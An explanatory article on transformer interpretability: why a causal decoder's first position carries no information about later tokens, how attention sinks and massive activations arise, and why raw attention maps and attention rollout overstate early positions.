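# Positional bias and the choice of token position when interpreting transformer models

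## What does it mean to let one token position stand for a whole sequence?

A transformer is a neural network that takes its input as a sequence of small pieces, called tokens, and computes a separate vector for each one. Almost all current language models and many image models are transformers. Researchers studying how these networks work often want a single vector for a whole sentence or image, so they commonly take the vector from a fixed position, usually the first or last, and treat it as a summary of the whole input. This is reasonable in some models, but in others the vector at that position holds no information about the sentence, and the software doesn't warn the researcher.

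### Tokens, hidden states and attention

A tokenizer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token's place in the sequence is its token position, or index, which programmers count from 0. The network looks up a vector for each token (its embedding) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for a position after a given layer is called that position's hidden state. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, a documentation page for the company's transformer library. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 130 hidden states, ten from the initial lookup and ten after each layer, and anyone who uses one of them to represent the whole sentence leaves out the other 129.

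Within a layer, attention is the only step that moves information between positions. The remaining steps, a small feed-forward network and some rescaling, treat every position separately. For each position i, attention computes a weight Aᵢⱼ for every position j and returns the weighted average of the vectors that those positions supply:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) are three linear transformations of the hidden states, d is the length of a key vector, and softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1. In a small example from *The Token Not Taken* (2026) with the tokens "refund", "order" and "please", the final position places about 30.9 percent of its weight on "refund", 44.0 percent on "order" and 25.1 percent on itself. About three quarters of the weight used to compute the new vector for "please" is therefore on the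 other two tokens.

The mask M determines which positions are available. In a decoder, the type of transformer that generates text, Mᵢⱼ is minus infinity whenever j comes after i, and softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero. This rule, called the causal mask, lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the keys and values of past tokens therefore never change as the text grows, so a program can store and reuse them. The mask also limits what an analyst can learn from a token's hidden state, which cannot include information from later tokens. An encoder such as BERT, a 2018 model from Google, has no causal mask. Its attention is bidirectional, so every position can draw on every other.

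Many models also insert special tokens that correspond to no word. Decoders often start with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at position 0. BERT's tokenizer puts a classification token, [CLS], at position 0 and a separator, [SEP], at the end, as Hugging Face's *BERT* page documents. For this reason the four words "this is a test" come out as six positions in the code of a forum thread, *Where to pick-up embedding data from BERT model?*

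### Where the vector comes from and where the credit goes

The read-out position is the token position whose hidden state an analyst takes to represent the whole sequence. In code, it is a single index. Libraries store hidden states in an array with three axes (batch, sequence, hidden size), so `hidden[:, 0]` selects the first position of every sequence in the batch and `hidden[:, -1]` selects the last. Both conventions are common. The BERT pooling layer in NVIDIA's *core.models.bert.pooler* takes the hidden state of one specific token, such as the first, while the GPT-2 classifier in vLLM, a library for running language models, takes that of the last token.

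The alternative is to combine several positions into one vector, which is pooling in the stricter sense. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) defines the mean embedding over a set of positions as the sum of their final hidden states divided by the number of positions. Hugging Face's documentation for the GPT-2 configuration lists "first", "last" and "mean" as values of the same setting, and changing that value changes which part of the input a classifier can use.

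An attribution involves a second choice of position. It assigns credit for a model's output to input tokens, or to positions, features or components inside the model. For example, an attribution might be that the output depended more on token 7 than on token 3. Suppose a sentiment classifier reads GPT-2's last position, and a researcher computes the gradient of its score with respect to each input embedding and finds the largest value at position 1. The attribution then gives the most credit to position 1, even though the read-out position is the last one. A researcher can get either of these wrong without the other. The vector at a poor read-out position lacks the information in question, while a poor attribution method credits a position that had little effect on the output.

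Attention maps can cause confusion here because both choices appear in the same table. Row i contains the weights that position i gives to each position, and column j contains the weights that position j receives. People loosely call both row 0 and column 0 "the attention of the first token", but they look very different in a causal decoder. Row 0 is always a 1 followed by zeros, whereas column 0 often contains large weights because the first token in many models is an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of attention whatever its content.

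### Positional bias and its possible sources

Positional bias is a systematic preference for certain positions that the content at those positions does not explain. It can come from the data, the model or the attribution method.

If the decisive words in a training set tend to appear in the same position, a model can learn the position instead of the words. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) cites two earlier papers in which the position of signal words biased models towards a particular class. An attribution that favours such a position may accurately describe a model that has learned this shortcut.

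A model can also favour certain positions because of how it works internally. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, treats the causal mask as a directed graph in which the first token can influence every later position but receives nothing from them. This asymmetry exists before training. For trained models, *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports profiles of how much each position matters to each layer. Scrambling the words hardly changed these profiles (correlation above 0.99). This is good evidence that the content of the text doesn't cause the bias, but weaker evidence that the method doesn't, since the same gradient-based measure produced the profiles before and after scrambling.

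Kamp and colleagues tested for positional bias using data that gave no reason to favour any position. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, an updated version from 2024, on strings of 20 tokens, some of them random sequences of full stops and commas. They assigned the labels at random, so the classifiers had nothing to learn and performed at chance. An unbiased method should rank each of the 20 positions as the most important about equally often. On ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured index 0. The team measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distribution of top-ranked positions and a uniform distribution, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1, over ten training runs. For the full stops and commas, the distance was 0.66 with plain gradients and 0.16 with integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

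Both methods were applied to the same networks, so the gap between the two figures has to come from the methods. The source of the remaining bias is less clear. Kamp and colleagues expect it to come from the method and not from the model, but random labels only rule out the fine-tuning data as a source. A positional bias learned in pre-training would remain, as would an effect of the random seed, which they themselves list as a source of bias. This matters in practice because if the bias lies in the data or the model, the attribution can still be true, and the dataset or the network needs fixing.

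### Why position 0 of a causal decoder carries nothing about later tokens

A poor read-out position can be worse than noisy, since the first position of a causal decoder provably carries no information about later tokens. Let the input be the tokens x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, and let h₀(ℓ) be the hidden state of position 0 after layer ℓ.

1. Before the first layer, h₀(0) is the embedding of x₀, possibly with a fixed code for position 0. It depends on x₀ alone.
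2. In row 0 the causal mask leaves a single position open, position 0 itself. A softmax over one score equals 1 whatever the score is, so A₀₀ = 1 and the attention output is the value vector V₀, which the layer computes from position 0 only. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, derive the same result.
3. The layer adds this output to the old hidden state and applies its feed-forward network and rescaling, all of which act on each position separately. Hence h₀(ℓ+1) = Fℓ(h₀(ℓ)), where Fℓ is a function that the layer's weights fix.
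4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 through all L layers gives h₀(L) = F(x₀). The tokens x₁ to xₙ do not occur in it.

Adding layers does not let later tokens influence position 0, because in Lee's graph no path leads from a later token back to it. Marcotte and Bruna (2026), in *Universal interpolation for deep residual self-attention networks*, prove a stronger result for attention-only networks. In these networks, each layer multiplies the first token's vector by a matrix that is the same for all inputs, so any linear relation among the first-token vectors of different sequences persists at every depth. In particular, two sequences with the same first token have identical vectors at position 0 in every layer. Feed-forward networks make the dependence on x₀ nonlinear, but the vector at position 0 still depends on nothing else.

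Now let x₀ be a BOS token. It is the same in every input, so h₀(L) is a constant vector, c. A probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states to test what information they hold) computes something like σ(w·c + b) and returns the same probability for every sentence. Its accuracy is exactly 50% on a balanced test set, and on an unbalanced one it can do no better than always predicting the more frequent class. The gradient of its score with respect to every later token is zero, and replacing those tokens doesn't change the score. Any remaining attribution falls on the BOS token, which a reader could mistake for a finding about the model.

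A toy decoder illustrates this with two inputs, "good film" (labeled positive) and "bad film" (labeled negative), each three tokens long including BOS. Each hidden state is a single number, initially 1 for BOS, 3 for "good", −3 for "bad" and 2 for "film". The only layer adds to each position the unweighted average of the numbers at the positions that position can attend to. The last two columns show the same layer without the causal mask.

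| Position | Token | Causal, "good film" | Causal, "bad film" | Bidirectional, "good film" | Bidirectional, "bad film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | BOS | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | good / bad | 5 | −4 | 5 | −3 |
| 2 | film | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

At position 0, the causal decoder computes 1 + 1 = 2 for both sentences, so any threshold puts them on the same side and the probe gets only one right. A second layer would turn both values into 4, so they would still be equal. At position 2, the decoder computes 2 + (1 + x₁ + 2)/3, where x₁ is the number for "good" or "bad". This gives 4 for "good" and 2 for "bad", which a threshold of 3 separates. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1/3 at position 2 and 0 at position 0, where x₁ does not appear in the sum.

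Without the mask, position 0 becomes 1 + (1 + x₁ + 2)/3, which is 3 for the positive sentence and 1 for the negative one. The probe now works, and the gradient to the decisive word is 1/3. BERT also lacks this mask, and `hidden[:, 0]` picks out its [CLS] token. *MaxPoolBERT* (Behrendt, Wagner and Harmeling, 2025) explains that the classifier receives only this token's representation during fine-tuning. Information from the whole sentence can reach [CLS], although that doesn't guarantee that [CLS] summarises the sentence well. In a decoder script, the same line of code reads a constant.

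Zhu and colleagues tested this contrast on working models. Without changing the weights, they opened row 0 of the mask in one layer while the model processed its prompt, so that the BOS token could attend to the entire prompt. On four models that take images and text, average accuracy rose by between 1.2 and 1.7 points over the same models with step-by-step prompting alone. These gains are not much larger than the spread the team reports, so they are weak evidence of how useful the intervention is. They are consistent with the proof, in which the first position stays empty because of the mask and not because of any property of the BOS token itself.

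The vector at position 0 is constant only if the text starts with a BOS token. GPT-2's tokenizer does not add one by default, according to Hugging Face, so position 0 then holds the first word of the text. In the toy example that word is "good" or "bad", and a probe at position 0 scores perfectly. If the texts were "film good" and "film bad" instead, the probe would score at chance. In real text, first words often correlate slightly with the label, so such a probe may score somewhat above chance just by picking up the first word. This could be mistaken for weak evidence that the model has encoded the sentiment of the sentence at its start.

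Later positions have a milder form of the same limit, since position k cannot encode tokens k+1 and beyond. Springer and colleagues illustrate this with "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". The hidden states of the first three words are identical in the two sentences, so any average that includes them overstates the similarity. To fix this, they feed the text in twice and use only the second copy, whose early tokens can attend to the entire first copy. When they averaged just the opening words of the second copy on Mistral-7B, a decoder from 2023, sentences with the same opening but different endings got different embeddings, which were typically closer when the endings agreed in meaning. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) extends the method to tasks that need a label for each token, where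 performance after fine-tuning improved with every further repetition. When a causal decoder processes a text only once, the last position is the only one that can draw on all of it.

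## Why does the first token attract so much attention?

In many decoders, most of the attention goes to the first token, even though its hidden state contains no information about the rest of the text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that almost 80 percent of the attention in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B goes to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in a typical prompt.

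Researchers had described this pattern under other names by 2019, including in BERT. Xiao and colleagues coined the term "attention sink" in 2023 while looking for a more efficient way to generate very long texts. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that they stored the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, which worked until the first few tokens dropped out of storage. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, then rose by orders of magnitude. It fell again when they kept four initial tokens in storage permanently.

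### A head with nothing to fetch

Each layer contains several attention heads, which run the attention computation in parallel with separate query, key and value matrices. Some heads have a very narrow function. Barbero and colleagues examined one in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Most of the time there is no apostrophe, but softmax still makes the attention weights add up to 1. Spreading them evenly would add an average of irrelevant tokens to the hidden state. The head instead puts them on the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), which has the shortest value vector in the sentence, so the head's output is close to zero.

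Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured how the first token of Llama 3 8B gets such a high weight. Before scaling and softmax, a query q and a key k have the score

q·k = |q| |k| cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. From about the second layer on, the first token's hidden state is much longer than those of other tokens, but its keys and values are much shorter. A short key on its own would give a small score. The first token's key makes up for this with its direction, which is much closer to that of the queries than the direction of the other keys is.

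The first token can draw most of a head's attention even with a short key, and this can shrink the head's output. In a made-up example, suppose a query has length 4. The first token's key has length 2 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query, so its score is 7.2. Twenty other keys have length 5 and a cosine of 0.1, so each scores 2. Softmax (leaving out the division by √d) gives the first token about 90 percent of the weight and the other twenty about 10 percent between them. If the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and the others have length 1, the head's output can be at most about 0.19 long, whereas it could be as long as 1 without the first token.

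### How common sinks are

To count sinks, Gu and colleagues take a text of T tokens and compute the average weight that position k receives from itself and all later positions:

αₖ = (1/(T − k)) · Σᵢ Aᵢₖ, with i running from k to T − 1

The sink rate of position k is the share of the model's attention heads for which αₖ exceeds 0.3. This threshold is a practical choice with no deeper justification. The sink rate tends to fall as texts get longer, so all the measurements use the same text length, T = 64. The table gives the reported rates for position 0.

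| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0.0% |

The sink persists in random sequences, so it doesn't depend on the meaning of the text. The zeros in the last column occur because Mistral and Llama add no position code to the embeddings. If all tokens are the same, every position averages identical value vectors and ends up with the same hidden state as position 0, so no position stands out. GPT-2 adds a different vector at each position, which keeps position 0 distinct.

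Chat versions of these models have similar sink rates to the base versions, and even Pythia-14M, with only 14 million parameters, has sinks. Sinks develop during training. In small Llama-style models that Gu and colleagues trained on 5 billion tokens, the sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the sink rate was 18.2 percent at the end of training.

The team also used these small models to test the softmax explanation directly. In one variant, each head had an extra learnable key whose value vector was fixed at zero, so any weight on it added nothing to the head's output. The sink moved from the first token to the extra key, with a rate of 73.3 percent, and the validation loss hardly changed (3.72 against 3.73). When the team gave the extra key a fixed value vector of length 20, the sink returned to the first token. Another variant replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which sets each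 weight separately and doesn't make the weights add up to 1. The sink rate fell to 0.4 percent, and the loss was slightly better, at 3.70. Forcing the sigmoid weights to add up to 1 brought the sink back, at 30.2 percent. This is good evidence that making the weights add up to 1 produces the sink, at least in models of up to a billion parameters, the largest in the sigmoid experiments.

### Where massive activations come from

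The first token's hidden state is so long because a few of its dimensions, or channels, hold very large values. Mingjie Sun and colleagues named these values "massive activations" in 2024. By their definition, a massive activation is a value above 100 that is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden states. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition.

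Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a different team, traced the values through Llama and Qwen models:

1. Position 0 attends only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed matrix to its vector in every text. In the early layers this turns the vectors of very different first tokens towards one shared direction s.
2. An early feed-forward network amplifies whatever lies along s. In a few channels its output is approximately λ(s·h)², where h is the rescaled hidden state and λ is very large. This happens in the second layer of Llama 2 7B and the seventh layer of Qwen3 8B.
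3. Every layer adds its output to the existing hidden state. What the middle layers add in these channels is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations, which therefore persist until one or a few late feed-forward or attention blocks add values of similar size and opposite sign.
4. Before each attention step, normalisation rescales the hidden state to a fixed length. With 4,096 channels, one of them at 1,000 and the rest at 1, the large channel becomes about 64 and each of the others about 0.06. Almost all differences between first tokens disappear, and their keys end up in a space of one or two dimensions.

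The fourth step gives the sink heads a nearly constant key, and they can learn queries that match it. It also explains how a very long hidden state can have short keys and values, since its length is removed before the key and value matrices are applied.

In each of the seven models, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations at position 0, but the same tokens rarely did so later in a text. The tokens that didn't produce them at position 0 were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed in training. Full stops and newlines can also produce massive activations later in a text, because in early layers they attend mainly to themselves, much as the first token does.

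Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested this by making the token at position 15 attend only to itself in every layer, in texts without BOS. The sink rate at position 15 rose from 0.1 to 74.2 percent in Llama 3.2 3B and from 0 to 50.9 percent in Qwen2 7B, and very large activations appeared there too. In Mistral 7B it rose much less, from 3.7 to 15.1 percent. These models encode position by rotating queries and keys (RoPE). Giving the first token's key the rotation of a random later position did not substantially reduce the sink in any of the five models tested, so the first token's position code is probably not the main cause.

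By contrast, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found a circuit in the smallest GPT-2 that does depend on the position code. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to the embedding at each position, and the first feed-forward network turns the vector for position 0 into one with extremely large values in three channels. The key matrices map these channels onto the direction of the query bias, a constant vector that GPT-2 adds to every query, so position 0 gets a high attention score from every later position, whatever the tokens are.

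They checked this on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, measuring the average weight that tokens in the second half gave to position 0 in layers 4 to 11. The average was normally 56.3 percent. It barely changed, to 56.1 percent, when they set the first token's embedding to zero but kept its position vector. Replacing the position vector with that of position 1 reduced it to 1.7 percent. Removing the query bias left 25.1 percent, and removing the key weights for the three large channels left 36.7 percent, whereas removing those for three random channels had no effect. The circuit therefore accounts for most of the sink in GPT-2, though something else must contribute. It can't explain sinks in general, because they also occur in models without a query bias, without feed-forward networks or without any position code.

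### Do massive activations cause the sink?

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace both the attention sink and a loss of variety in the middle layers' hidden states to massive activations at the BOS token. They studied models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues disagree. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The last column of the table below gives the size of the largest activations.

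| Change | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function (DynamicTanh) | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss from positions 1,024 to 4,096 only | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Gate on each attention output channel, computed from the hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

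In the second and third rows, the activations shrink by a factor of 7 to 25 but the sinks remain. In the fourth row, the activations are ten times larger and most of the sinks disappear. Owen and colleagues also tried DynamicTanh in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47, and attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less than before.

It would be wrong to read these results as showing that massive activations do nothing in ordinary models.

 

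Sun and colleagues trained each variant from scratch, so the model could learn to form a sink another way when the usual mechanism was unavailable. Ran-Milo and colleagues instead intervened in a trained model, where removing the key weights for the three large channels weakened the sink by about a third. Massive activations are therefore probably part of how the sink works in most existing models, but a model can form a sink without them.

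Trained models also differ in how much they depend on these values. When Owen and colleagues set them to zero at the layer where they first appear, the perplexity of Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text rose from 5.13 to 8,977, while that of Falcon-2-11B rose only from 4.91 to 5.28. Replacing the values with their average over other texts had almost no effect on either model. The values therefore behave like constants and carry little or no information about the particular text.

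### Do sinks prevent over-mixing?

Barbero and colleagues propose a more general reason for sinks, which is that they limit how much hidden states mix. Attention adds a weighted average of other hidden states to each one, and repeated averaging makes the vectors more alike. In a stack of pure attention layers, which have no feed-forward networks and don't keep the old hidden state, the differences shrink exponentially with depth. Real transformers have feed-forward networks and keep the old state, but Barbero and colleagues argue that deep models with long inputs still risk mixing too much.

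They measure mixing by how strongly the final vector vⱼ of token j responds to a small change in the embedding of token i, and derive an upper bound:

‖∂vⱼ(L)/∂vᵢ(0)‖ ≤ Cᴸ · Σ (product of ᾱ along the path)

The sum covers every path from i to j through the L layers. The constant C limits how much one layer can amplify a change, and ᾱ is the attention weight of one step, summed over heads, with an extra term for staying at the same position. If a sink reduces all weights between ordinary tokens to a fifth of their original values, a path with three moves between different tokens contributes only 1/125 as much. Position 0 is a good place for the remaining weight because the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the representation there. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real model changing a token also changes them.

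Their first test replaced "greatest" with "best" in a passage about Shakespeare. The change spread much further through Gemma 7B's hidden states when they removed BOS. This fits the argument, but Owen and colleagues found that Gemma models also predict text worse without BOS, so the unfamiliar input may explain some of the difference.

If the argument is right, larger models should also have stronger sinks. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the sink rate was 46.0 percent in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers), 73.5 percent in the 70B model (80 layers) and 78.3 percent in the 405B model (126 layers). The deeper models are also wider and have more heads, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth. Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia, but at their threshold of 0.3 the Llama models already score above 90 percent and have little room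 to rise.

The evidence on context length is more contradictory. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each and found essentially no sinks with a context of 128 tokens, and more with longer contexts, up to a plateau. In the larger models of Sun and colleagues, the sink rate was 42.1 percent with a maximum context of 256 tokens and 46.0 percent with 4,096. Both results could be right if the effect levels off early. But the rate fell to 13.0 percent when only positions from 1,024 onwards counted towards the loss, and to 1.2 percent when only those from 2,048 to 4,096 did. This is harder to explain, because over-mixing should be worst in long contexts, so training on them alone ought to strengthen the sinks. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when predicting from nearby ones.

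Barbero and colleagues also suggest that sinks may be necessary for capable long-context models. The gate results in the table above are evidence against this. An input-dependent gate multiplies a head's output by a factor computed from the current hidden state, so it can reduce the output directly. One such gate per head reduced the sink rate to 6.4 percent without worsening perplexity, whereas gates that depended only on position left it at 41.1 percent. A model probably needs some way to switch a head off depending on the input, and in a standard transformer the first token provides one. Switching heads off also reduces mixing, so this is compatible with much of what Barbero and colleagues argue. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* also argues that sinks and massive activations both limit mixing, but it questions whether the activations are the main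 cause of the sinks.

### What BOS changes, and sinks at other positions

Whether the sink belongs to the BOS token or to position 0 depends on how the developers trained the model. They usually join documents end to end and cut the result into chunks of equal length, so a chunk can start with any token. Barbero and colleagues varied this in models of 120 million parameters, with these results for the first position:

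| Training | Test input | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No BOS | Text alone | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| BOS at the start of every chunk | BOS and text | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| BOS at the start of every chunk | Text alone | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| BOS before every document, attention only within documents | BOS and text | 83.3% | 2.67 |
| BOS before every document, attention only within documents | Text alone | 50.2% | 2.68 |

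If BOS was always the first token during training, removing it makes the attention sink disappear and the model's predictions very poor. Models trained without BOS use whatever token comes first as the sink.

Gemma resembles the model in the third row. On a short test sentence, Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B only when the input included BOS. The Gemma 3 models had them either way, but the activations were much smaller without BOS. An analyst who forgets BOS, or whose software leaves it out, may therefore be studying quite different internal activity.

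Kiya and colleagues separated the effect of the BOS token from the effect of its position by swapping BOS with the token at position 15. In Llama 3.2 3B, the sink mostly stayed at position 0, which kept a sink rate of 88.6 percent, but BOS had a rate of 43.1 percent at its new position, so the model had two sinks. In Mistral 7B, the sink mostly followed BOS, which had a rate of 63.8 percent at its new position, while the rate at position 0 dropped from 98.3 to 16.8 percent.

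Training data can also move the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training chunk with random ones, the sink shifted to position 1, where the sink rate was 14.1 percent, compared with 2.0 percent at position 0. When they always put the same token at position 1 or 2, the sink appeared there. Designers can also add a separate sink, but it replaces the first token less completely in larger models than in the small ones with an extra key. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), a learnable sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others.

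Punctuation and ordinary words after the first token can also attract attention or carry massive activations. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model without BOS, Owen and colleagues saw attention split between the first token and a full stop. In Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models, they found massive activations on words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold". Masking out position 0 would miss all of these later tokens.

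The position of a sink also limits what information it can hold. Some researchers think sinks only absorb unused attention, while others think models use them to store information for later. *BOS Summary* cites recent work closer to the second view, which argues that the sink encodes structured, global information that affects the output. A BOS token at position 0 of a standard causal decoder can only supply a learned constant, which contains nothing about the current text. A sink at a full stop can draw on the words before it, so it could hold information about them. If the full stop also has massive activations, however, normalisation would hide much of that information from the attention heads.

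## Does heavy attention to a token show that it matters?

Heavy attention to a token doesn't show that it contributed much to the output, although people often read attention maps this way. If it did, the first token would be the main reason for almost every prediction in a decoder with a strong sink, even when that token is BOS, which carries no information about the text. This reading fails for two reasons. Within each head, the attention weights leave out what the attended position supplies. Combining the maps of many layers also favours early positions, even when no token is special.

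### One head: weight times value

An attention weight is only a multiplier. In each head, position i receives from position j the vector

cᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ W_O Vⱼ

where Vⱼ is the value vector and W_O, the output matrix, converts it to the size of the hidden state. A weight of 0.8 on a transformed value of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08. A weight of 0.1 on a transformed value of length 2 adds one of length 0.2, which is more than twice as long. In 2020 Kobayashi and colleagues proposed using the length of cᵢⱼ instead of the bare weight, and this norm-based correction needs nothing beyond the model's own activations.

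The correction has a gap of its own, because lengths ignore direction and two long contributions can cancel. A method from 2022 called ALTI compares each contribution with the sum instead. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, use a score of this type:

Sᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖aᵢ‖ − ‖aᵢ − cᵢⱼ‖)

Here aᵢ is the sum of all contributions to position i, and ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score is how much the sum shrinks when one contribution is removed. The table applies all three measures to a made-up head. "Refund" and "please" push the hidden state in opposite directions, and BOS pushes it at a right angle to both.

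| Token | Attention weight | Length of transformed value | Length of contribution | Share by length | Share by S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 24% | 44% |
| refund | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 | 61% | 56% |
| please | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 15% | 0% |

The sum has the entries 0.15 and 0.08, which add up to 0.23. Removing "refund" lowers this total to 0.13, and removing BOS lowers it to 0.15. Removing "please" raises it to 0.28, so "please" scores zero even though it did change the output. BOS gets 80 percent of the credit under the raw weights, but 24 and 44 percent under the two corrected measures, which both rank "refund" first.

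Correcting for the length of value vectors usually makes a large difference for attention sinks, since their value vectors tend to be very short. The attention weight can still be informative. In the apostrophe head of Gemma 7B, a high weight on BOS shows that the previous token was not an apostrophe. But this is information about the text near the current position, and an attention map makes it look as if BOS itself were important.

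Even a corrected contribution describes only what one layer added at one position. Later layers may amplify it, cancel it or ignore it.

### Many layers: attention rollout

After the first layer, the hidden state at position j no longer stands for token j alone, since attention has mixed other tokens into it. High attention to position 7 in layer 20 could therefore mean that the model is using token 3. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to trace the credit back to the input by multiplying the attention matrices of all layers:

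P = A(L) · … · A(2) · A(1)

The entry Pᵢⱼ is the sum, over every path from input token j to position i, of the product of the weights along that path. The last row is usually the one of interest, because a decoder predicts the next token from its last position.

Suppose there are three tokens and every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and the positions before it. The rows of each attention matrix are then (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). After one layer, the last position gives each token a third of the credit. In the second layer it again takes a third from each position, but those positions now hold mixtures:

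⅓ (1, 0, 0) + ⅓ (½, ½, 0) + ⅓ (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) = (0.611, 0.278, 0.111)

A third layer gives (0.787, 0.176, 0.037). The first token has more than 20 times as much credit as the last, although no head gives it extra weight and there is no attention sink. The causal mask alone produces the difference. Through three layers, six paths lead to the last position from the first token, three from the second and one from the last. A path traced backwards also cannot leave the first position once it gets there.

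A real layer adds its output to the old hidden state, so information can also stay at its position. Abnar and Zuidema account for this residual connection by averaging each attention matrix with the identity matrix, which maps every position to itself. The table shows the last row of the product for the same three tokens. In the last column, attention has a weight of only one tenth and the identity matrix nine tenths.

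| Layers | Attention only | Half attention, half identity | One tenth attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.167, 0.167, 0.667 | 0.033, 0.033, 0.933 |
| 2 | 0.611, 0.278, 0.111 | 0.319, 0.236, 0.444 | 0.066, 0.063, 0.871 |
| 3 | 0.787, 0.176, 0.037 | 0.453, 0.251, 0.296 | 0.098, 0.089, 0.813 |
| 12 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.944, 0.048, 0.008 | 0.356, 0.207, 0.437 |

Averaging with the identity matrix only delays the drift to the first token. After three layers the result looks reasonable, with most of the credit at the two ends. After 12 layers, the depth of the smallest GPT-2, almost all the credit has moved to the first token, as it does without averaging.

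*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) solves the same problem for long texts, again assuming even attention and a constant mixing weight α. After H layers, the last token keeps a separate share of the credit equal to (1 − α)ᴴ, and the rest follows a curve that rises towards the beginning of the text. With α = ½ and 12 layers, the last token gets 0.02 percent of the credit and the first tenth of the text gets about 92 percent.

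An attention sink makes rollout concentrate credit on position 0 faster. If every later position gives 80 percent of its attention to position 0 in every layer, a rollout that weights attention and the residual connection equally assigns position 0 at least 78 percent of the credit after three layers and 99.8 percent after 12. The result would be nearly the same for any text, so a rollout map of such a model isn't evidence of how the model processed a particular text.

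### The collapse theorem

The toy example uses even attention, but the drift doesn't depend on it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove it for networks that consist only of single-head softmax attention layers with a causal mask. These networks have no residual connections, no feed-forward networks and, in the basic version, no position codes. The theorem needs two further assumptions. The query and key matrices must stay below some fixed size in every layer, and the product of the value matrices must not grow without limit. For every position i, the rollout credit of the first token then approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. For a later token j, counting from 0,

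Pᵢⱼ ≤ C(1 − jε)ᵗ

where t is the number of layers after the first, and C and ε are constants between 0 and 1.

The assumptions keep all attention scores within a fixed range, and softmax gives every finite score a positive weight, so every weight the causal mask permits is at least a fixed ε > 0. Token j has j tokens before it, so in each layer at least a fraction jε of its credit moves to them, and the causal mask prevents that credit from returning.

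How fast this happens depends on ε. Herasimchyk and colleagues derive ε = 1/(n·eᴹ) for a text of n tokens whose scores differ by at most M within a row. With n = 1,000 and M = 10, ε is about 0.00000005, which makes the bound almost useless for a network of 80 layers. The theorem describes a limit but doesn't show that any particular model has come close to it.

Wu and colleagues also cover other masks. If each position can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, the credit still converges on the first token, but more slowly. If every position can attend to a block of tokens at the start, the credit converges on that block, and each token in it keeps a share.

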